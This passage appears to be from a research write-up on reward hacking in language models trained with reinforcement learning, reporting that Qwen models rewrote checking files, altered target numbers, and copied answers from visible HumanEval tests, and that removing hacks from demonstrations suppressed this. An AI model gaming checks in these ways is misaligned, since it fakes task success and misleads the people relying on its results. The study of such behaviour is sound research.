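The demonstrations seem to have influenced the type of hack too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the checking file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from the reward alone, always changed the target number in the problem. The two models differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause.

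Some of this behaviour carried over to HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. Over the whole of training, the share of solutions passing the visible tests that another model flagged as hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These hacks typically copied answers from the visible tests, something the models had not learned to do in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. The results are consistent with that, but also with a mixture of narrower habits, like the kludges Mallen and Shlegeris describe.

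When the researchers removed the hacks from the demonstrations and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any condition they tried. Filtering worked here but failed in the perfect-labels experiment, perhaps because the prompts didn't ask o4-mini to hack and its honest solutions were therefore less likely to contain reasoning that leads to hacks.
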